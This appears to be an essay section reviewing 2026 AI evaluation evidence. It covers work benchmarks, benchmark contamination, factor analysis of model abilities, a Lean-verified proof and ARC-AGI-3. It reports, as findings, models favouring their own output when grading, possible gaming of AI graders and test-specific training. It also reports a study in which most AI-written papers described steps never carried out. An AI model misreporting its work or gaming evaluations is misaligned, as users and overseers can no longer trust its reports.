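Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, so a customer relying on it would have thought them interchangeable. But Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard for staff on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a firm that asked a model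 to grade the results could have missed that the people's work was better.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a possible explanation for Astra's low score. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but surprisingly bad at working out what a user wants. If he is right, the index measured a real ability that was less useful to Epoch than for scoring well on benchmarks. His view is based on using the model and collecting other people's reactions, so it still needs to be tested.

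Epoch's evidence is limited too, because a dozen or so tasks from one small organization cannot show how models would do in a hospital or a bank. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, it can always report that they fail at the rest.

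### Searching through two thousand files

In larger tests of office work, AI systems also finished very few tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four simulated company projects, each several weeks long. A model might have to prepare a board presentation from hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that contradict one another. Graders check facts and requirements one by one and judge the quality of the analysis and presentation separately, so a polished document doesn't raise the checklist score. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

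To help interpret those figures, suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The requirements of a real task are not independent, but the pattern roughly holds. A model can do most of every task correctly and still finish almost none of them. A modest gain in reliability can then let it finish many more.

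Part of the difficulty was finding the right information. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that required reading five or more files. An exam question usually comes with all the information needed to answer it, which may be one reason exam scores overstate how well a model will do office work.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, designed its GDPx benchmark to be a harder test. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. When the firm released it at the start of November 2026, the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored zero in finance and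 law at launch. In one finance task, about a private equity fund buying most of a snack company, the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

Those fields give no partial credit, so a zero does not mean the work was worthless. Some of the leading models also lose points because their safety filters refuse tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues consider both the full ranking and one without biology and cybersecurity defensible. Refusals matter to a customer who needs biology work done, but may not matter to someone who wants to know how capable the model is. SemiAnalysis chose tasks hard enough to leave room for future models to improve, so a score of 19.3% is not an estimate of how much of an ordinary job AI can do.

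### These tests are benchmarks too

Epoch's tasks, AA-Briefcase and GDPx are all fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they rank different models highest. OpenAI ranks first on GDPx. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which combines the checklist with the scores for analysis and presentation, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15.

Developers can choose benchmarks that favor their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it cited another work benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

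Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three earlier tests of this kind. They expected progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness. But they thought a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession, because the tasks were too well defined and self-contained, and someone still has to decide what the task is.

Like any other test, a test of real work can leak, or developers can train their models for it. GDPval is OpenAI's public set of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which sells tasks written by experts, extended it with private tasks and compared models on both versions.

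| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private extension | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder private tasks would lower every score, but they would not readily explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. Practice on tasks like the public ones could explain both the lower scores and the change in ranking, much as it explained why American third-graders did well on the math test their district published and badly on another. But the comparison covers only five models and comes from one vendor, Mercor, which has a commercial interest in persuading developers that public tests are no longer enough.

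The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that professionals completed for pay. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count the project as automated if the AI's is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The highest automation rate was 2.5% at launch. Eight months later it was 16.1%, The Decoder reported in July 2026, so even the best system still failed about five projects in six.

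Records of how people use AI at work cover real tasks rather than artificial ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmark charts imply. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's models could manage in real work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected from METR's benchmark. This evidence is valuable, but employees choose what to delegate. If they give a model only short tasks, the records won't show whether it could do longer ones.

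### One ability or several?

When work tests rank models differently, some of the disagreement is noise. Some may arise because the models are good at different things, in which case no single number could rank them properly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee split Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

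The choice of tests therefore affects which model ranks first. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, says that Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week. The models didn't change, but Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 under the first version and by 57 to 55 under the second, and the two tied at 53 under the third.

Psychologists have faced this question about people since Spearman proposed his general factor of intelligence. They use latent factor models, in which each score depends partly on a hidden ability and partly on error. If one hidden ability accounts for most of the agreement among AI systems' benchmark scores, researchers may call it general ability.

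Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), argues that factor analysis goes wrong for AI because models vary so much in size, and bigger models do better at nearly everything. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other, and a factor analysis will find a strong common ability. If they correlate at 0.70 instead, the correlation among models of the same size is only (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17, so the "general ability" would mostly reflect the number of parameters.

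Computer scientists have the opposite habit. Their scaling laws predict performance from size, but the versions Kearns examined ignore measurement error, so they mistake quirks of particular benchmarks for abilities. He combined the two approaches. In simplified form, each ability depends partly on the number of parameters, *N*,

*η* = *β* log *N* + *u*

and the scores then depend on the abilities, with some error, as in an ordinary factor model. The term *u* is whatever ability a model has beyond what its size would predict.

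Kearns fitted his model, an ordinary factor model and a scaling-law model to a large set of results from a public leaderboard. His model fitted better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalize needless complexity, and the dominant factor that had seemed to represent size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model did. Predicting scores on new benchmarks is a good test because a model that fits only the quirks of old ones should do badly.

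The thesis makes it harder to treat a single strong factor as proof of general intelligence, including the one Zhang and colleagues found after giving models equal practice, but it does not rule out general intelligence. Extra parameters might give a model a real all-round ability, in which case removing the effect of size would also remove some of that ability. Kearns also needed models whose size is public, and companies seldom disclose the size of the leading models. If those models are similar in size, differences in training probably matter more among them.

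### Proofs and attacks that anyone can check

A polished report can describe work that never happened. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and collected 135 papers. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, as Inc. Russia reports, usually because the paper described steps the system had not carried out. (GPT-6 Astra did the checking and also wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, so its lead over the other systems is doubtful.)

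Mathematics offers a much stricter check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

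This is stronger evidence of ability than any benchmark score in this field. The answer could not have been in Claude's training data, because nobody had found it. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however confident or well written it is. Nobody designed the problem to be within a model's reach, whereas benchmark writers usually need tasks they can solve themselves.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but this takes far less work than following the proof. A program can check only what somebody has written down, which is also why SWE-bench's faulty hidden tests caused trouble.

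A proof does not show who deserves credit for it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". The result is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude can do when an expert chooses the direction than of what it would have attempted alone.

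A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. Alpöge released no conventional paper because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he said he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That should help, but even a correct proof may not show mathematicians why the theorem is true, which they also want to know.

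OpenAI's results from October come closer to giving a success rate than a single triumph does. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open, though it would be a very low exam score. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

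Reporting only the successes does less harm with proofs than it did with Chatbot Arena scores. When a developer publishes the best of 27 scores, part of that score is luck, but a valid proof is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. Someone who wants to predict whether the model will solve the next problem still needs to know about the failures.

Attacks in cryptography can be checked in a similar way, by testing whether they recover what they should. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, found an attack on HAWK. This digital signature scheme was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for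 example, would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Their response is better evidence than a panel's rating would be, because they had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack.

In the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch would have turned down research plans from the best Claude model it tested. These results are compatible because a model working on a proof can check each attempt with Lean and try again thousands of times until one succeeds. No program can reject a dull research plan, so the model has to recognize dull plans itself. High scores on problems with a reliable checker are therefore good evidence of how a model will do on other such problems, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on problems without one.

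### ARC-AGI-3

The hardest result to interpret comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test built to resist preparation. It is a successor to Chollet's puzzles and follows his idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. Players get a series of small games without instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions they need. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

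Within months, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. In that announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model had used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

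In MindStudio's description of the adapted setup for the earlier Astra, the main change is that the model keeps its reasoning from one step to the next. A person who forgot every conclusion after each move would also struggle with an unfamiliar game. If ChatGPT normally keeps that reasoning, the adapted setup is a fair test of the product. But it is a poor basis for comparing Astra with models tested without it, and under equal conditions Astra scored nine points lower than Fable.

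Software around the model affects other results too. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that on ShellBench, a test of everyday errands, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. Astra had the best overall score, but it succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks.

The choice of setup cannot explain most of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, since even 70.3% is far above 1%. Either the models got better at learning, or developers prepared them for games of this type, or both. A developer could invent thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model on them without seeing the test's own games. The model would then start the test with a lot of relevant practice, though it is supposed to start with none. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team called Astra's result a real advance in interactive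 reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

Experiments could separate the explanations, because they lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | If the model has become better at learning | If it has practiced similar games |
|---|---|---|
| Give it new games from the same designers | High score | High score |
| Give it a very different kind of game | High score after some play | Much lower score |
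| Let it play one difficult game repeatedly | It improves as people do | It improves little |
| Give older models the same practice | It keeps most of its lead | It loses most of its lead |

New games from the same designers would expose memorized answers but could not distinguish these two explanations. The last experiment erased most of the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. Outsiders can run it on a commercial model only if the developer discloses how it trained the model and lets them train older models.

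The evidence from different games is mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The improvement came from successive models, so it is not evidence that any one of them learned while playing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems that engineers had built for robots. Controlling robots is very different from working with text and code, so this supports the view that the model has a broader ability. However, Anthropic's phrase "never explicitly trained" doesn't rule out training on related tasks.

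Epoch has also tested repeated play, using the long and complicated board game Earthborne Rangers. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* quotes Epoch's finding that people started with low scores and that the best of them mastered the game after five rounds. No AI that Epoch had tested did so, though *Friday Charts* says that GPT-6 Astra had probably not been tested yet. If Astra or its successor improved over five games as quickly as the best people did, practice on small puzzle games would be an unlikely explanation for its 100% score on ARC-AGI-3. If it played the fifth game no better than the first, that score would look much more like the result of a skill it already had before the test.
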